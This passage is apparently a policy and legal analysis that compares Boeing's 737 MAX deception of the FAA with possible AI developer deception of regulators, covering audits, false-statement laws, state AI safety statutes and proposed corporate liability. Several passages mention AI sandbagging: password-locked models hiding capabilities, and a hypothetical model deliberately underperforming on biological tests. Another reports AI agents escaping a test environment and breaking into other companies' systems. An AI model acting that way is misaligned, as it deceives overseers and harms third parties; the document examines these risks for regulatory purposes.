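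Brundage and colleagues allow for the possibility that a company will deceive its auditors. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much an auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible, so audits in the near term could still miss the kind of deception Boeing admitted.

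Better access would still have helped in Boeing's case. The paper lists internal messages, approval emails and staff interviews among the things an auditor might see. Other Boeing employees knew that MCAS had changed, so an auditor who talked to the engineers as well as the technical pilots would have had a good chance of finding out. Freedom to question people throughout the company would have mattered more for preventing this fraud than whether the auditor was public or private.

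### Deceiving the regulator

*Certified Safe* (2024) deals more directly with deception. It proposes requiring developers of the largest AI models to get a federal regulator's approval before training a model and again before releasing it, in a process adapted from the FAA's. The regulator would list requirements for each model, and the company would run experiments to show that the model met them. The report rates fraudulent test results as a "blurry" challenge to this scheme, meaning nobody can yet say how serious it is. It rates the secret use of unapproved models as a "deep" challenge, which could defeat the scheme unless much more research is done.

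Boeing is one of its examples of cheating. The report says that in 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement and "covered up knowledge of unsafe systems" while the MAX was being certified. These are separate events. The waiver concerned cockpit alerts, and the report's source for it is a *Seattle Times* article about Boeing pressing the FAA to relax the rule. Asking a regulator for an exemption is lobbying, which can be harmful without being deceptive. For the cover-up, the report cites a February 2020 news story that prosecutors were investigating whether Boeing's chief pilot had misled regulators. By 2024 Boeing had admitted the deception, which supported the claim, but a jury had acquitted the pilot, which weakened it. The admission was also narrower than the report's wording, because Boeing admitted hiding how widely MCAS could operate but not that the two pilots knew it was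 unsafe.

*Certified Safe* cites the Justice Department's 2021 announcement of the fraud charge in two footnotes. One uses the $2.5 billion settlement to show that companies face serious consequences for breaking the rules, though most of that sum was compensation. The other supports the argument that AI companies have a strong reason not to cheat, because they need approval for a new model every year or so and a regulator that catches them can make the next approval slower and harder. Boeing seldom needs approval for an entirely new design, which might explain why it took the risk.

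This could deter some AI companies, but Boeing already had reason to fear its regulator, and it dealt with the FAA constantly. According to the House report, the agency had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing by 2015, and the settlement that resolved them took effect in January 2016, the year the deception began. A company that needs frequent approvals also has more chances to cheat and more to lose from each delay.

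The report's other example, Volkswagen, is closer to what AI evaluators worry about. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with "defeat devices" that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. When regulators noticed the difference, the company gave them false or incomplete technical explanations. Regulators learned about the devices in August 2015, when an employee disclosed them against supervisors' instructions.

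Volkswagen corrupted the test, while Boeing's pilots withheld a fact from the AEG, which was relying on Boeing's description of the plane. An AI developer could do either. *Certified Safe* describes research on "password-locked" models, which act less capable than they are unless the user enters a password, and warns that a company could have one model approved and then release another. A regulator could guard against this by repeating tests in secret and checking that the approved model is the one in use. Those measures would not have caught Boeing's omission, because the AEG did not know there was anything new to test. To catch an omission like that, a regulator needs companies to have a duty to report changes and employees to feel safe coming forward.

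### Profit and speed

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) that AI executives may sincerely care about safety and still take shortcuts when a launch date is near, and that these shortcuts then become habits. It concludes that voluntary promises are not enough and that AI companies need binding rules.

It contains several errors about Boeing. It says that Boeing "pleaded guilty to fraud" that week, but the company had only agreed to plead guilty, and the judge later rejected the deal. It calls MCAS an autopilot, but MCAS was a separate system that acted while the pilots were flying by hand. "Negligence", in the title, is also the wrong word for a crime that requires intent to deceive.

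The argument about incentives is stronger. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training, although the evidence of management pressure comes mainly from the House investigation, not the criminal case. But Boeing is an awkward example for the article's conclusion, because aviation already had binding rules, a specialist regulator and criminal penalties. The case supports making rules that a regulator can check and enforce, which is harder than just passing rules.

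In *Navigating AI Compliance*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) place Boeing among eleven corporate and industrial failures, including Lehman Brothers, Theranos and Chernobyl. They sort the causes into three types: leaders who do not support compliance, procedures and training that do not match a company's policies, and individuals or automated systems that fail to do what they should. One of their main warnings for AI is against habitually putting speed and market share ahead of safety, and they recommend checks by outsiders.

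Whether the Boeing case counts as a failure by individuals or by leadership depends on whose account one accepts. In 2021, prosecutors described two technical pilots who misled a regulator, while House investigators described a failure of leadership. The remedies differ too, because supervising the two pilots better would not address a company-wide goal of avoiding simulator training.

In *AI's Wide Open*, Rhue and Washington (2020) treat the 737 MAX as a case of AI gone wrong, writing that Boeing released the plane with "a faulty AI system" before it was ready. MCAS was control software that followed fixed rules, not AI. They recommend that automated systems draw on many sensors and be "legible to the last person in the chain". This advice still fits the crashes, because MCAS relied on one sensor and was not mentioned in the pilots' manuals.

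Calling MCAS an AI system obscures one difference that matters for regulation. Boeing's engineers knew exactly when MCAS could act, and could have told the AEG in a sentence. The developer of a large AI model often can't say in advance everything the model will do, so it may misinform a regulator by mistake.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in late December 2020, less than two weeks before prosecutors charged Boeing. Brundage and colleagues mention the act's limits on self-certification of safety-critical systems and its stronger protections for whistleblowers, but its disclosure rules are more relevant to the fraud.

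A company seeking approval for an airliner must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the plane's flight path without a command from the crew, including what the system is for and how it can fail. The company must also report any later design change that makes its earlier account materially wrong. The flight manuals must describe the system. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

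These rules cover almost everything that went wrong with the information about MCAS. They also make enforcement easier, because the FAA can penalize a company for knowingly staying silent without proving that two people conspired to deceive it. An AI law could copy this by listing the facts that developers must disclose, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, and requiring an update whenever a new version makes an earlier report untrue. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI audits, which they say should state their assumptions and lapse when those stop being true. The AEG's provisional approval in 2016 rested on such an assumption, which was already false.

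A duty to inform the agency would not have fully solved the problem, because the FAA's airworthiness staff already knew of MCAS's wider range but the AEG did not. An AI rule would need to ensure that updates reach whoever relied on the old information, particularly if several agencies and private auditors each examine part of a model.

### Aviation's safety record

There is a good argument that all of these writers make too much of one aircraft. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, and gives this as a reason to model AI approval on the FAA's process. Manufacturers' employees did certification work throughout those years, so delegating it is at least compatible with a very safe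 industry.

The count of two deaths leaves out the 346 people killed on the MAX, because foreign airlines operated both planes that crashed. But the FAA had certified the design, so a measure of how well it approves aircraft should include those deaths. The House investigators also thought the good safety record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

Flying is extremely safe, even counting the MAX, and that record is evidence for requiring approval before a dangerous product goes on sale. It is weaker evidence that the same method would work for AI. The FAA's rules for large airliners contain thousands of specific conditions, which the agency could base on decades of experience with aircraft. *Certified Safe* accepts that nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI, and it considers writing an equivalent list of requirements perhaps the most serious obstacle to its proposal.

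## Could an AI company be punished for deceiving a regulator?

Suppose two employees of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) are testing a model before release. They find that it can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Reporting this would delay the launch, so they agree to tell a government testing center that the model has no such ability, and one emails the center a false summary of the results.

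In the United States, employees who deceive a regulator, and their company, could face criminal charges under federal laws that aren't specific to AI. Those laws are much less useful if the company keeps quiet or sincerely believes its own false report. New state laws on AI cover some of those cases, but their penalties are far smaller than the one Boeing paid.

### The federal crimes

Most of the example fits the charge against Boeing, conspiracy to defraud the United States. Two people agreed to deceive an agency, they knew the summary was false, and the email helped carry out the plan. The company would be responsible for their actions, as Boeing was for those of its two pilots.

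It is harder to establish whether the deception obstructed a lawful government function. The AEG clearly had one, because it set pilot training. The closest equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary created it, and legislation to establish it in law was still pending, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A defense lawyer could argue that the lie obstructed no decision, because the office had no power to stop a launch.

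That argument would probably fail. The conspiracy law protects all of an agency's lawful work, not just its power to refuse permission, and in 2020 Congress passed a law directing the standards agency that houses CAISI to work on measuring and testing AI. But the company could still contest the point, an option Boeing did not have.

The federal false-statements law, section 1001 of the criminal code, avoids most of this difficulty. Under this law, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. Prosecutors don't have to prove that two people conspired, so one dishonest tester would be enough. A statement is "material" if it could influence the agency, whether or not it does. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an agency can have "jurisdiction" over a matter even if it can't make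 binding decisions about it. The law would therefore very likely cover a lie to CAISI in a voluntary review.

Each crime carries up to five years in prison for an individual. For a company, the maximum fine could again be twice the gain, and launching a major model months early could be worth far more than Boeing's estimated saving on simulator training.

### Silence, mistakes and divided knowledge

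Lying in a voluntary review is riskier than saying nothing. Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact, but only when the speaker has a legal duty to disclose it. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the concealment convictions of David Safavian, an official who had asked for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist and left out relevant facts. Prosecutors argued that asking for advice gave him a duty to disclose them all, but the court disagreed. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably answer some of CAISI's questions truthfully and decline to answer the rest. A half-truth meant to mislead would be riskier, because the conspiracy law covers dishonest means of any kind.

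Both crimes also require someone to know the truth. If the testers had missed the model's ability because their tests were poor, the summary would be false but nobody would have lied. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on willful blindness instead, which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. A manager who canceled a test for fear of the result might count as willfully blind, but one who canceled it to save money probably would not.

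In large companies, different employees often know different relevant facts. If the testers honestly report the ability to their manager, but the employee who writes to CAISI never sees their report, then no single person has both known the truth and made the false statement. Courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what different employees knew, and are especially reluctant to allow it when the crime requires an intent to deceive. Boeing seems to have been in this position until November 2016, because its engineers knew of MCAS's wider range before Forkner did.

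### State laws and the EU AI Act

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that bans false statements by frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, forbids a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost identical wording. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in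 a single incident, and lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as an example.

The false summary would therefore break these laws, and a state would not have to prove that anyone knew it was false. The company would avoid liability only if its statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an honest report based on careless testing could still be illegal.

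The state laws also require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Leaving the biological finding out of that report could break the law even if everything in the report was true. The company can redact some information, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it has to explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

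A state still has to find out about the lie. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 2028. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must check compliance with both the false-statement ban and the safety framework, and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. In the example, that should include the original test results.

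Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Its power to impose these fines began in August 2026.

| Law | Good-faith exception | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
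| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Same as California | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
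| EU AI Act | No separate exception, but the Commission must show intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How large the penalties are

A $1 million fine is about 0.4% of Boeing's $243.6 million penalty in 2021. It is also about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The largest developers earn many times more, so it would barely affect them. A state could treat several false statements as separate violations, but it would need 244 at $1 million each to match Boeing's penalty.

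Amendments to California's SB 53 before it passed cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The European fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover and exceeds Boeing's penalty once turnover passes about $8.1 billion.

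The ban on lying about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) provide fines only for large ones. Illinois has the same gap. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so people harmed by a false safety statement could not use these laws themselves.

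No state appears to have brought a public case under these bans yet. The closest example is a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which Fortune covered in February 2026. It accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI had followed its own rules, which outsiders can check more easily than whether it hid a test result.

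### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It followed a longer draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under the bill, in the public report that accompanies a new model, a developer could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or give a false impression about required subjects. The bill has the same good-faith exception as the state laws.

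The maximum would still be $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation for as long as it stayed online, the possible fine would pass Boeing's penalty after 244 days. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who joined the reporting system could sue. Auditors would be entitled to speak to staff as well as read documents, which would have been useful in Boeing's case.

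In other ways, the bill is weaker than the laws it would displace. It requires proof that the developer knew its statement was false, and its ban on false statements covers only the public report, so it would not cover the email in the example. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting rules for catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill creates criminal liability only for willfully violating an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model.

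The bill could still strengthen criminal law indirectly. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be required by law to review incident reports and license independent evaluators. Deceiving that official would obstruct a function that Congress had clearly assigned, which would remove the main doubt about using the conspiracy law.

Congress had not passed any of this by the fall. In September, LegiScan still listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in committee. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law, passed the House Science Committee 29–0 in June. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

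### Lies to consumers

State attorneys general have so far relied on consumer-protection law. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

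These suits are about what OpenAI told the public, and the states can win without showing that it misled any agency. Consumer-protection laws often don't require proof of intent either. But these laws would fit the example poorly, because the false summary went privately to a government office and no customer read it. If the company then advertised the model as having passed a government review, it might have deceived consumers too.

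### When an AI system causes harm and nobody lies

Fraud law does not apply when an AI system does something its developer neither intended nor hid. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but the agents are not legal persons, and Slabe thinks no existing offense clearly covers OpenAI's conduct.

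Older cases also suggest that prosecutors would struggle. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, even though prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but found no basis for charging the company. Just Security cites both cases to show that it is hard to convict a technology's maker without strong evidence that the company knew of a specific danger and disregarded it.

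Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes treating an AI system somewhat like an employee. If a company controls the system and benefits from it, the system's conduct would count as the company's. Courts could then apply the rules that already make companies responsible for their employees, and infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behavior.

Slabe has three objections. First, good safeguards would not affect the company's guilt under the rule. Second, a pattern may be expensive to investigate and hard to prove. Third, prosecutors would still have to show that the AI's behavior fits a definition of the crime that was written for people.

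Diamantis's approach could also have an odd result if the model deliberately performed badly on the biological tests and the staff honestly reported the results to CAISI. The company might be guilty of deceiving the government through a model that had also deceived the company. That risk would give developers a strong reason to watch for such behavior, but punishing them seems harsh if they had used the best tests available.

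Slabe instead proposes a new crime modeled on a British offense of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions, so the trial would examine its safeguards rather than the AI system's mental state. Slabe argues that the company should have to prove its precautions because it has the evidence.

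A company could challenge the reversed burden of proof. American law lets legislatures make defendants prove some defenses, but prosecutors must prove every element of the crime. Slabe calls the offense negligence "in substance", so the company could argue that negligence is an element and that prosecutors should have to prove it. Slabe replies that the Supreme Court has upheld convictions of executives for violations they did not commit or know about, while allowing a defense for executives who were powerless to prevent the violations.

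Deciding what counts as "reasonable" is a bigger practical problem. Few settled standards exist for containing advanced AI agents, and companies write most of their own safety frameworks. A jury might have to choose between experts who disagree about basic precautions, or a company might escape conviction by producing a thick file of procedures. Slabe would keep the defense anyway, because convicting a careful company would weaken the moral force of a conviction and discourage useful work. Slabe accepts that convictions would be rare and mainly wants the threat of one to change how companies behave.

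The offense would cover the false summary only if the model later caused enough harm. That makes it a poor replacement for laws against deceiving regulators, which can apply before anyone gets hurt.

### Would either proposal have changed the Boeing case?

The Boeing case is a useful test of both ideas, though Slabe does not cite it. Diamantis's proposal would have added almost nothing, because existing law already made Boeing responsible for what its human employees did, and prosecutors had a signed admission.

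A version of Slabe's offense covering ordinary software might have helped prosecutors more. They would have had to prove only that MCAS contributed to the crashes, which is much easier than proving that the fraud caused them. The deaths would have been part of the crime rather than a disputed consequence of it. Boeing would then have had to defend its precautions, including the choice to rely on a single sensor, and the evidence could have extended well beyond two technical pilots.

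But this would have happened only if prosecutors had taken the case to trial. They could instead have settled a failure-to-prevent charge, as they did the conspiracy charge, and still dropped the independent monitor. Britain's first deferred prosecution agreement, with Standard Bank in 2015, settled a failure-to-prevent charge too, in that case for bribery. But a British judge must first decide whether such an agreement is in the interests of justice and whether its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. O'Connor had no comparable power over Boeing's 2021 agreement, and neither Diamantis's proposal nor Slabe's would have given it to him.
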